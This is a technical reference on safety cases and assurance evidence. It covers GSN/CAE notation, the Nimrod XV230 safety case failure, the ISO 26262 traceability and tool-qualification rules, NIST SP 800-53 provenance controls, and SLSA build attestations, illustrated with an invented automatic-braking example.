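# Tracing and Combining Evidence in Safety Cases and Assurance Standards

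## What a safety case is and why the origin of its evidence matters

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is one kind of assurance case, a broader term that covers such arguments for any stated property, including security or availability. Companies that build or run hazardous systems write safety cases for whoever decides whether the system may go into service, usually a regulator, a customer or the company's own management. In Britain a company may not convey gas until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted its safety case. In Australia no one may build, run or decommission an offshore petroleum facility without a safety case in force for that stage of its life. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a handbook from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, lists these rules and others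 for railway signalling, nuclear sites, infusion pumps and road vehicles.

Older methods of assurance worked more like checklists. Engineers investigated accidents, wrote down the practices that would have prevented them, and required later projects to show that they had followed those practices. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, is a refined form of this approach, with 71 objectives for the most critical software. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out that such guidelines essentially specify the evidence a developer must produce but not why that evidence is enough. In an assurance case, the developer has to write those reasons down. Rushby accepts that the older approach has a good record with familiar systems, and he knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, as opposed to faulty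 requirements. He argues for assurance cases because that record is a poor guide to new kinds of system and new methods of checking them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement that an assurance case is meant to justify. "The aircraft is safe" is a weak claim until its author adds limits. SCSC uses the definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-1, in which a claim covers the values a property may take, the uncertainty about them, and the period and conditions for which the claim holds.

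In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) treat evidence, such as a test log, an inspection record or the output of an analysis, as a description of, or a pointer to, some observation or experiment. A test log does not establish a claim on its own. Someone has to judge that the log shows the claim to be true, and the case should include that judgement so that others can dispute it.

The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. In a small example from Rushby, a top claim rests on one item of evidence and one lower-level claim, or subclaim, and the subclaim rests on two more items of evidence. Real cases contain hundreds of such steps, and one item of evidence can support several of them. A step is deductive if true subclaims guarantee that the claim above is true, and inductive if they only make it likely. A subclaim is a necessary support if the argument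 for the higher claim fails without it.

Authors can write all this as prose, but SCSC prefers diagrams, arguing that cross-references in text break up the argument and readers often need several attempts to understand it. The two widely used notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. They represent the same things with different words and shapes.

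| Element | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "goal", a rectangle | "claim", an ellipse |
| Reasoning step | "strategy", a parallelogram | "argument", a rounded rectangle |
| Evidence | "solution", a circle | "evidence", a rectangle |
| Direction of arrows | from a claim down to its support | from the support up to the claim |

GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Rushby finds that the larger difference is in emphasis. CAE users write more about why each step is justified, while GSN users concentrate on the overall structure, so a reader can often understand the general argument from the diagram alone. He criticizes both notations because some of their symbols have no exact meaning. Two engineers working on separate parts of a large case may therefore interpret the same subclaim differently, and the software tools do not check for such differences.

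### Four questions about an item of evidence

A test report can fail to support a claim in several ways. It may not be authentic, because the laboratory never issued it or someone has altered it since. An authentic report may be inaccurate, because it contains readings from a badly calibrated instrument. An accurate report may not cover the case at hand, if the laboratory tested last year's version or tested only in dry weather. And a report that passes on all these counts may still not bear on the claim, because the system would have passed the test whether or not the claim was true.

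SCSC groups much the same four questions under two requirements, that evidence be trustworthy and that it be relevant. Trustworthy evidence comes from competent and authorised people, who keep it under version control and open to audit. To show relevance, SCSC asks the author to justify any difference between the conditions under which the evidence was obtained and the conditions in the claim.

Reviewers easily miss a failure of coverage, as an example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows. A team tests software with a test oracle, which is whatever means the team uses to decide whether each test passed. To show that the oracle is sound, the team cites its extensive validation against the previous version of the system. But if the requirements have changed even slightly since then, that validation gives no information about how the oracle handles the changed ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude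 that the evidence is worth nothing unless the team can say more about what changed and how the oracle works. The old validation may still support the oracle for the unchanged requirements, but the oracle has to be sound for all of them.

Bearing on the claim has a numerical test. Write P(e | c) for the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | not c) for the probability of seeing it if c is false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

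(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose a sound system passes a test 90% of the time and an unsound one passes it 30% of the time. A pass then scores 0.5, which is the difference between the two rates divided by their sum (0.6 / 1.2). If both kinds of system pass 90% of the time, a pass scores zero, however carefully the laboratory ran the test. A negative score marks evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually advise putting figures on these probabilities, and think "low", "medium" and "high" will often do. The benefit comes from having to ask what one would have seen if the claim were false.

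### Provenance and traceability

A reviewer needs two kinds of records to answer the four questions. Provenance is the record of where an item came from, who or what produced it, from which inputs, and how it has changed since. Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links in both directions between hazards, requirements, design, tests and claims. SCSC's advice that claims and evidence should be "traceable to their source" does not distinguish between the two, but one can be inadequate even when the other is sound.

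Evidence can have complete provenance but incomplete traceability, or the reverse. A supplier might hold a leak test for a fuel coupling, with the tester's signature, the part's serial number and the pressure gauge's calibration certificate, but nobody has linked the test to the fuel-leak hazard. An engineer who starts from the hazard then finds no evidence, and an engineer who redesigns the coupling gets no warning that the test needs repeating. In the reverse case, a software requirement is linked to the hazard it addresses and to a test report, and the links can be followed back from the report, but the tester did not record which version of the software was running. The result may belong to a version that no customer has.

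Provenance helps mainly with authenticity and coverage. A link helps with bearing to a limited extent, because it records only that someone thought the evidence supported the claim, and that person may have been wrong. Neither guarantees accuracy. Engineers can store provenance and links together in an evidence graph, a network of claims, evidence, activities, people and tools.

### The Nimrod safety case

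On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, whose report the British government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in a bay beside one of the tanks. The aircraft had a safety case, and Haddon-Cave judged that preparing it with proper care would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

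BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said more loosely that the MOD outsourced the entire case in 2004–05. The review is the better source for the dates and the division of work; the later dates in the speech probably reflect when BAE Systems handed over its part.

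BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures overlap because a hazard could have both labels. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, had both and proved fatal. BAE Systems had never properly assessed it. For many of the open hazards, the reports contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

So the gap was visible in documents that the customer and the adviser both had. Haddon-Cave mostly attributes the failure to notice it to people not checking. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of the reports. The MOD team, which had given the project to a fairly junior person, did not read the reports carefully and also signed. Anyone who had followed the links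 from the claim that the aircraft was safe down to H73 would have found no assessment there.

The third phase made the gap harder to see. The MOD team went through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". Army Technology reported that the team leader later admitted that the team had graded an explosion in that bay "improbable", and that a higher grade would have required further action. From then on, a reader who followed the links would have found a reassuring rating. The reader would have had to check the rating's provenance, meaning who gave it and from what analysis, to see that it was unsound.

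Useful evidence was missing altogether. In the thirteenth chapter of the review (*XV230 Chapter 13*, hosted by the RAF veterans' association UKMAMS OBA), Haddon-Cave listed a lack of monitoring of trends in fuel leaks and a lack of analysis of past duct failures. Instead, people widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But BAE's predecessor, British Aerospace, did not add the permanent refuelling equipment, one of the three design flaws that Haddon-Cave blamed, until about 1989, so the earlier flights were not evidence that the aircraft was safe with it.

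Haddon-Cave concluded from the Nimrod case that safety cases should be short, light on documents and written in-house with help from the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft. He also wanted the MOD to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In the speech he was wary of diagrams, having seen GSN charts several yards long. He passed on a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York about diagrams in which all identified hazards are listed as acceptably mitigated, with a reference to the hazard log, when the real position is less clear-cut. The reader can follow the reference but will not find a finished argument in the log.

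The two demands are compatible if the argument is short and the detail is kept elsewhere but easy to find. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Lord Cullen said, in a passage that Haddon-Cave quotes, that a safety case need only point to the methods used and to where the details are. The MOD's current procedure, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, takes a similar approach. Staff keep one log of hazards for the whole life of a system, mark a hazard as closed instead of deleting it, and use the log as the primary source for the safety case. This preserves the history of each hazard, but a better log would not have made anyone read the entry for H73, which was already recorded as open.

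### An invented example: automatic braking

The rest of this reference uses an invented example with invented figures. A carmaker claims that its automatic braking function detects pedestrians well enough for use on public roads. The claim has four necessary supports. The carmaker's engineers assign each support a confidence, meaning the degree of belief that the evidence justifies.

| Support | Confidence | Records that should lie behind it |
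|---|---|---|
| The test data represent the road | 0.90 | where and when the cameras filmed, and how engineers chose the scenes |
| The detector met its target on those data | 0.95 | the test log, the labels and the scoring program |
| The tested build is the one installed | 0.99 | software identifiers from the test bench and from the car |
| A monitor catches unfamiliar scenes | 0.70 | trials on scenes unlike those in the test data |

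The 0.95 is how strongly the evidence justifies believing that the detector met its target, not the detection rate itself. The target might be to detect 99.9% of pedestrians within a certain distance. The third support serves the same purpose as the subclaim, in Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a sound test, that the tested software is the actual software. They would add one more premise, that nothing besides the listed supports could make the claim false. The braking example assumes this, which makes the carmaker's case look stronger.

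The first question is whether each of the four numbers can be traced: who arrived at 0.70 for the monitor, from which trials, on which build, and whether anyone has changed the software since. The MOD team's "Tolerable" would have failed this check. The second question is what the four numbers together justify believing about the braking function. The answer depends on the combining rule, which turns confidence in several supports into confidence in the claim above them.

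## What ISO 26262 requires of evidence for road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, meaning protection from harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from IEC 61508, a more general standard for such systems. ISO published the first edition in 2011 and the current one, in twelve parts, in 2018. Like DO-178C, the standard prescribes activities and the documents they should produce. It also requires a safety case, so a carmaker must use those documents as evidence in an argument for safety.

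Part 8 of the series, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), contains most of the rules about records. Its scope excludes a system's "nominal performance", so a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the case where a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in dark clothing. ISO 26262 covers software or hardware faults that make the car brake when it should not, or fail to brake when it should. Full compliance with ISO 26262 would therefore support only part of the carmaker's claim that its function detects pedestrians well enough.

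A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation, but the 2018 edition remains current. In March 2026, ISO still listed the new Part 8 as a second working draft. The Serbian standards body lists a 12-week ballot on the draft starting on 14 October 2026, which would end in January 2027. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the certification company UL, advised readers not to expect publication until some time in 2027, and the ballot dates fit that forecast. The scope of the draft Part 8 lists the same supporting processes as the 2018 edition.

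### One requirement from hazard to safety case

Suppose the braking function malfunctions on a motorway, so that the car brakes hard with nothing ahead and the vehicle behind runs into it. The carmaker's engineers rate this hazard for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in that situation), and controllability (how well the people involved could avoid the harm). They choose the second-highest class for severity, the highest for exposure, and the worst for controllability. A table in the standard converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest, and this combination gives ASIL C.

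The engineers then derive increasingly specific requirements. All of them inherit ASIL C, unless the engineers use ASIL decomposition to split a requirement between independent elements. The clause numbers below are from the 2018 edition.

| Step | Invented example | Record | Link to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis (Part 3, clause 6) | The car brakes hard with nothing ahead | Hazard analysis and risk assessment report | To the definition of the function and the driving situation |
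| Safety goal (Part 3, clause 6) | The car shall not brake hard unless a collision is imminent | Safety goals, each with its ASIL | Up to the hazard |
| Functional safety requirement (Part 3, clause 7) | The function shall request hard braking only for a confirmed object | Functional safety concept | Up to the goal, and across to the responsible part of the design |
| Technical safety requirement (Part 4, clause 6) | An object counts as confirmed after three successive camera frames | Technical safety requirements specification | Up to the functional requirement, and down to hardware or software |
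| Software safety requirement (Part 6, clause 6) | The software shall restart its count if a frame is missing or corrupt | Software safety requirements specification | Up to the technical requirement, and down to the code |
| Test (Part 6, clause 11; Part 8, clause 9) | Replay recorded drives with damaged frames | Verification specification and report | To the requirement and the software version |
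| Safety case (Part 2, clause 6.4.8) | Malfunctions of the braking function pose no unreasonable risk | Safety case | To all the records above |

Clause numbers can differ between editions of ISO 26262, so a citation to a clause should include the edition. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, by Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, places hazard analysis in Part 3, clause 7, because it uses the 2011 edition. In the 2018 edition, that clause covers the functional safety concept.

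The standard connects these steps at two levels of detail. The coarser level connects documents. A safety activity produces "work products", and a later phase has prerequisites, which are work products that an earlier phase must already have delivered. This ensures that the software team has the technical specification, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can tell which of several hundred technical requirements led to a particular line in the software specification.

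Clause 6 of Part 8 requires every safety requirement to have a reference to its source one level up, to the requirements derived from it or the design that fulfils it, and to its verification. Each requirement also needs a unique identifier, a status and an ASIL. An engineer can then trace the motorway hazard to the replay test, or a failed replay test back to the hazard it affects.

The references do not show that each derivation was right. A reviewer still has to look for the reasons somebody decided that three frames were enough. Chowdhury and colleagues use the quality criteria in clause 6, such as being unambiguous and verifiable, as acceptance criteria for requirements documents. These criteria concern how well an engineer has written a requirement, so a clear, verifiable requirement can still be inadequate for its hazard.

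The links also start from the listed hazards, so a hazard that nobody thought of has no links. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore insist that a claim such as "all hazards are mitigated" needs further support. They want the developer to argue that the search for hazards was thorough, that its results make further hazards unlikely, and that the people who searched were competent.

### Versions, changes and test records

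A link is useful only if the reader can find the right version of what it points to. Clause 7 of Part 8, on configuration management, requires a company to identify every work product uniquely and to be able to reproduce it later, including the conditions under which it was created. The company must also be able to trace the differences between earlier and current versions.

Clause 8 requires a change request to give the reason for the change and the configuration concerned. Engineers work out which work products the change would affect and how it could affect safety, and authorised people decide whether to accept it. Suppose the team wants to require four successive frames instead of three. Engineers can follow the links to the technical requirement, the software and the replay tests. But the change also delays braking for real pedestrians. At 30 frames per second and 50 km/h, the car travels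 almost half a metre further before the software confirms the object. The frame requirement therefore needs a link to the hazard of late braking as well as the hazard of unnecessary braking. Otherwise, the team may approve the change without considering its main disadvantage.

Clause 9 requires verification reports to identify the verified work product, the verification plan and specification, and the test environment and tools. A report must also state whether the item passed and give reasons for any skipped steps. Under these rules, the tester in the earlier example would have had to record the software version. Clause 10 requires every document to have a title, an author, an approver, a version identifier, a change history and a status.

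The rules of ISO 26262 preserve much of the provenance of a test result, including who approved the report, which version the team tested and with what tools. The standard's own terms are traceability, work products and configuration, and provenance is not among the twelve supporting processes that ISO lists in the scope of Part 8. The rules do less to establish authenticity, because an author's name on a report does not prove that she wrote it or that nobody has altered it since. No clause deals specifically with the origin of recorded driving data, although the replay tests depend on that data.

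If a supplier writes the detector software, it and the carmaker must comply jointly. They set out their responsibilities in a Development Interface Agreement, and clause 5 also requires them to identify the work products they will exchange. If the supplier sends only a certificate of compliance, the carmaker has a link to a document it cannot examine.

### Whether to trust the scoring script

The carmaker in the example replays 10,000 recorded drives, and a script marks each one as a pass or a fail by comparing the software's output with the expected result. If the script is wrong, the test report will be wrong too. *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2016) notes that a company that automates its testing must provide additional evidence about the tool.

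Clause 11 of Part 8 has engineers classify a tool, for a particular use, in two ways. Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. Engineers choose TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could do neither, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) is their confidence that they would prevent or notice such a malfunction, rated TD1 for high, TD2 for medium and TD3 for low. The two classes together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

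| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Despite the name, a higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the tool needs more scrutiny. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, the standard's term for showing that a tool is fit for its use.

The scoring script can hide a fault in the car, though it cannot introduce one. For example, it might read an empty log as a log without errors and record a pass for a drive that never ran. The script is therefore classified as TI2. If nobody checks its results, it is also TD3, which gives TCL3.

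An engineer could rescore a random 5% of the drives by hand. If the script scored 100 of the 10,000 drives wrongly, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is over 99%. If it scored only ten wrongly, the chance is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The carmaker might call this medium confidence and claim TCL2, but the standard gives no percentages for "high" or "medium", so the assessor could disagree. To reach TCL1, the carmaker might have a second person write another script from the specification, run it on every drive and investigate each difference in the results. The argument for TD1 would fail if both scripts used the same faulty file of expected results, since both could then give the same wrong result.

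For tools at TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four qualification methods: experience from earlier use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard. At ASIL C, the first two are "highly recommended" for TCL2 and the last two for TCL3. A new script has no record of earlier use, so validation is probably the easiest route. The team would run the script on logs with known answers, including empty and corrupt logs.

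### Credit for use on the road

Clause 14 lets a company replace some development evidence with a proven-in-use argument, which relies on field experience. The carmaker might use one to carry over frame-counting software from an older model. It would have to identify the software and its configuration, and analyse the field data and any changes to the software or its conditions of use.

The standard sets limits on the rate of observable incidents, which are reported failures that could have violated a safety goal. For ASIL C the limit is one in 10⁸ operating hours, at a statistical confidence of 70%. If no incident has occurred, the number of hours T that the carmaker needs for a rate limit λ is

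T = −ln(1 − 0.70) / λ ≈ 1.2 / λ

This comes to 120 million hours for ASIL C. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would take three years to reach it. For ASIL D the limit is ten times stricter, and the same fleet would need 30 years.

These figures are only as reliable as the reporting. A driver whose car brakes briefly for no reason may never tell the manufacturer, and that hour is then counted as free of incidents. The analysis of changes matters just as much. It would have undercut the appeal to the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, because the aircraft's permanent refuelling equipment was less than 30 years old.

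### Who confirms the safety case

Part 2 of the standard covers the management of functional safety. According to the contents list from DIN, the German standards body, clause 6.4.8 covers the safety case, and the rules on confirmation measures, which are independent checks, start in clause 6.4.9. The company should add work products to the safety case as its teams complete them.

ISO 26262 defines three kinds of confirmation measure. In a confirmation review, a reviewer examines an important work product, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case. In a functional safety audit, an auditor checks whether the company followed its processes. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the system has achieved functional safety and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

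How independent these people must be depends on the ASIL. For an ASIL C safety case, the reviewer must come from another team and answer to a different direct superior. For ASIL D, the reviewer must also be independent in management, resources and authority over release, and so must belong to another department or organisation. The reviewer of the hazard analysis must always be this independent, whatever ASIL the analysis assigns. This makes sense because a team could otherwise reduce the scrutiny of its own work by underrating a hazard.

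Independence does not ensure diligence, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case shows.

The standard leaves the assessor to decide how strong the evidence must be in total. It has numerical targets for random hardware failures but none for software or for the safety case as a whole. For many activities it has tables of methods, graded for each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended or neither. According to ISO, the methods in a table "contribute to the level of confidence" that the company has met the requirement. The general rules do not specify how much each method contributes or what total is enough. A company may replace a listed method with another if it justifies the choice. If one carmaker replayed 50 recorded drives and another replayed 50,000, both could say that they had used the method, and the assessor would have to judge whether 50 were enough.

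Chowdhury and colleagues counted 519 requirements in Parts 2 to 9 of the 2011 edition and found that about 5% matched their principle for evidence specification, under which the attributes that the standard lists for a document become acceptance criteria. This figure is only a rough indication of how much judgement remains, because it depends on how they sorted the requirements, and the 2018 edition may differ. It is consistent with their description of the standard as mainly process-based. To turn the process into an argument, they had to rewrite steps as claims. For example, they changed "Hazard analysis and risk assessment" to "Safety goals are verified".

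The wording of standards also causes disagreement. In *Model-Based Specification of Safety Compliance Needs for Critical Systems*, De la Vara, Ruiz and colleagues (2016) observe that practitioners typically have to show that they meet thousands of criteria, and that safety standards can be ambiguous and inconsistent. Suppliers develop their own interpretations, so an assessor may have to decide what a requirement means before judging the evidence for it.

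### How companies keep the evidence

The main surveys of industrial practice are old and cover many industries together. *Evidence Management for Compliance of Critical Systems with Safety Standards* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 52 practitioners from 15 countries and 11 application domains. Most companies checked by hand whether their evidence was complete and what a change would affect. They organised evidence as text more often than as diagrams, and frequently used checklists and expert judgement to assess it. Few companies had adopted the techniques that researchers had put considerable effort into.

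A larger survey dealt with how changes affect safety evidence. In *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2014) received 129 responses to an online questionnaire between November 2013 and January 2014. They discarded those that contained only background information or looked careless, which left 97, from 28 countries and 16 domains. Nearly half of these respondents had found the survey through LinkedIn groups and about a third through personal invitations, so they were not a random sample. Most had at least five years' experience of the work.

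The respondents reported little automation and complained most often about inadequate tools. Changes most often affected the results of manual verification and validation, so in the braking example the hand-scored drives would be an obvious place to look for outdated evidence. No respondent reported a commercial tool that analysed how a change affected every type of evidence. The survey team also concluded that companies should probably improve how they manage changes to the safety case itself.

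Part of the difficulty in tracing evidence is the variety of links. In *Towards a Model-Based Evolutionary Chain of Evidence for Compliance with Safety Standards*, de la Vara, Nair and colleagues report a poll of 15 partners in OPENCOSS, a European research project on certification. Respondents identified 27 kinds of traceability between types of evidence, and most called such traceability a major concern. They chose matrices, which are tables with one type of item in the rows and another in the columns, more often than any other way to manage it. De la Vara and colleagues add that companies usually avoid modifying a certified system because they might have to produce the evidence again.

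All these answers are at least twelve years old. The 52 practitioners had replied before the larger survey began in 2013, since its organisers invited some of them to take part again. ISO 26262 was then about two years old, and 13 of the 97 respondents to the larger survey worked mainly in the car industry. The results are therefore weak evidence of how carmakers work in 2026, especially about software tools, which change quickly. The reliance on expert judgement is more likely to have lasted, because the 2018 edition still has no rule for combining the evidence in a safety case.

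## What NIST SP 800-53 requires and what a signed record proves

ISO 26262 requires a carmaker to record who approved a test report and which software version the team tested, but anyone can type a name on a report. Information security has stronger rules for protecting records. The best-known collection is Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies use it for their information systems, and a carmaker would adopt parts of it by choice or because a customer's contract required them.

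The final draft of the current revision of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) describes the publication as a consolidated catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a safeguard, such as keeping logs or checking files for changes. Unlike a safety case, the catalogue does not require its users to state a top claim and argue for it. The published version also uses "assurance" more narrowly, to mean confidence in the security or privacy capability that the controls provide. A hospital could therefore implement the controls faultlessly on an infusion pump that delivers the wrong dose.

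### The provenance control

The control closest to the subject of evidence is SR-4, in the catalogue's supply chain family. According to Cloudaware's *SR-4 Provenance*, an organisation must "document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" of the systems, components and associated data it specifies. NIST's explanatory note, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04*, defines provenance as "the chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" to such systems, components and data.

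The definition covers objects and data. The carmaker could list its replay-test logs in the blank and would then have to keep their history. Listing the claim that the detector works well enough would achieve little, because a reviewer needs the reasons for believing the claim, and SR-4 does not cover them.

SR-4 has four optional additions, called enhancements. The first is to identify the organisations, processes and people in the supply chain. The second is to give systems and critical components unique identifiers, such as serial numbers or radio tags. The note in *SR-4 Provenance* adds that the identification should be good enough for a forensic investigation after an attack. The third is to check that a delivered component is genuine and unaltered. The fourth is to validate what a critical product is made of and where it came from, which *SR-4(4) Supply Chain Integrity* from myctrl.tools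 calls its "pedigree".

A software pedigree usually starts with a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components with their suppliers, versions and dependencies. If someone discovers a flaw in an image-decoding library, a carmaker can search these lists to find every model that contains the library. However, a supplier may omit a component, and a correctly listed component may still be faulty.

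Someone could falsify a provenance record. The explanatory note to SR-4, as given on myctrl.tools, advises organisations to consider procedures for preventing and detecting unauthorised changes to these records. Other controls contain the detailed requirements.

### Which controls bind

An organisation must implement a control in the catalogue only if the organisation, or someone with authority over it, has selected that control. An agency rates its system as low, moderate or high impact under the federal standard FIPS 199 and starts from the matching security baseline, a ready-made selection of controls in the companion volume SP 800-53B. It then tailors the baseline by adding controls or by removing them with a justification.

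| Control | What the organisation must do | Security baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| SR-4, provenance | Keep valid provenance for the systems, components and data it names | None |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Log what happened, when, where, with what outcome, and who was involved | Low, moderate, high |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs from unauthorised access, change and deletion | Low, moderate, high |
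| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep evidence strong enough that a person cannot credibly deny a given action | High |
| SI-7, integrity | Use tools that detect unauthorised changes to chosen software, firmware and information | Moderate, high |
| CM-14, signed components | Block the installation of chosen components unless they carry a digital signature under an approved certificate | None |
| SA-10, developer configuration management | Make the developer control and document changes | Moderate, high |
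| CA-2, control assessments | Have assessors judge whether the controls work as intended | Low, moderate, high; the assessors must be independent at moderate and high |

SR-4 and CM-14, the two controls that most directly concern where software came from, are in none of the three baselines. UpGuard's *SR-4*, a security vendor's reference card, leaves the baseline field empty. At high impact, an enhancement of SI-7 partly makes up for the absence of CM-14 by requiring organisations to cryptographically authenticate the components they choose before installing them. At moderate impact, an agency can meet its baseline and still install unsigned software.

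CA-2 assessors examine the controls, so their work differs from the independent assessment in ISO 26262, though the two may look similar. They could find that a test laboratory protects its logs perfectly without checking whether its tests were sound.

### The current release and the overlays for AI

NIST (2025) issued the current release, 5.2.0, on 27 August 2025 in response to an executive order on cybersecurity. The release is mainly meant to make software updates and patches more secure. NIST's web page *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), last updated in July 2026, lists the changes. Three are additions, including a standard format for logs and an analysis of why an update failed. Another revises the part of SI-7 on verifying software before use. SR-4 is not on the list, and NIST did not change the baselines.

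NIST is also preparing overlays (selections of controls tailored to one kind of system) for AI systems. In an outline for a January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) planned five volumes: an overview and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It planned to publish drafts of the first two by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. That schedule has probably slipped, because on 20 October 2026 the January outline was still the newest document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025). That day's update changed the name, because an executive order of 29 September had required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

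The outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. The controls NIST proposes for predictive AI include SR-4, SI-7 and SR-11, which concerns counterfeit components. If NIST keeps SR-4, users of the overlay would have to record provenance, which no baseline requires. CM-14 and AU-10 are in neither the list nor the moderate baseline, so under the current outline a user could document a model's origin without any signature. NIST warns that the list is incomplete, and either control could still appear in the public draft.

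### One attestation, step by step

An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party about how an item was produced or checked. Software developers widely use two specifications for attestations. The in-toto framework, which began at New York University, provides a common format. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), from the Open Source Security Foundation, specifies what a record of a software build should contain and grades how hard the record is to forge.

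Suppose the carmaker's build server compiles the braking software into a single file.

1. The server computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every bit of the file. With the common SHA-256 method there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The statement names the file and gives its hash.
2. The server adds its own identity, so that a reader can tell which build system made the file.
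3. It records the inputs: the source repository, the exact revision of the code, the settings of the build, and the compiler and libraries as far as it can identify them. SLSA does not demand a complete list of these dependencies, even at its third level.
4. It signs the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed these exact words and that nobody has changed them since.
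5. Before installing the file, the factory runs a verifier, a program that applies the carmaker's policy. It checks the signature, recomputes the hash from the file it received, and compares the builder and the source with those the policy allows.

Whether these checks catch a bad file depends on what the policy specifies. Suppose the carmaker rents its build server from a cloud company, and an attacker uses the same service to compile a malicious copy of the braking software. The service will sign a true statement that it built the file. The signature and hash will be valid and the builder will be on the approved list, so only comparing the source repositories will reveal the problem. An old release with a known fault would pass even that comparison unless the policy also specifies which versions are acceptable.

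SLSA grades builds in levels, and a higher level rules out more ways of forging the record.

| Build level | What the builder provides | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the file was built, possibly unsigned | Replace the file and write a new record to match |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service generates and signs | Interfere with the service during a build, for example by stealing the signing key from inside a build step |
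| 3 | The same, with builds isolated from each other and the key out of reach of the build steps | Put malicious code in the source or in a library, or take over the build service itself |

The attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020, shows why the build needs protection as well as the finished file. The attackers put malware on the company's build system that swapped in a modified source file while the software was compiling. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own certificate and sent it to customers as an update. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The isolation at level 3 makes such interference harder, but an attacker who fully controls a build service can make it sign any statement.

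### Is the tested build the one installed?

The third support in the carmaker's case, assigned a confidence of 0.99, is that the tested build is the one in the car. Attestations are good at supporting this kind of claim. The carmaker needs three records that contain the same hash. The build server's attestation links the hash to a revision of the source code. The test laboratory signs a second attestation, which gives the hash of the file it tested, the test configuration and the result. For the third record, the car's control unit computes and reports the hash of its installed software. If all three hashes match, the tested file is the installed file.

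The first difficulty is that the laboratory may not have tested that file. Replaying 10,000 recorded drives is much quicker on ordinary computers than on a car's control unit, and software for the two has to be compiled separately, so the hashes will differ even if nobody has made a mistake. Build attestations can show that both files came from the same source code, but the files may still behave differently. Different processors can round numbers differently, and a detector's score that is just below the threshold on one may be above it on the other. The carmaker therefore needs a further argument that the two files behave alike, perhaps from repeating a sample of the drives on the real control unit.

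The hash also covers only the data it was computed from. A braking function often depends on files stored apart from the program, such as calibration values for the camera or the weights of a neural network. If a garage replaces the calibration file, the car's behaviour changes but the program's hash stays the same. The carmaker therefore has to list every file that affects braking and record a hash for each, or one hash for the whole set.

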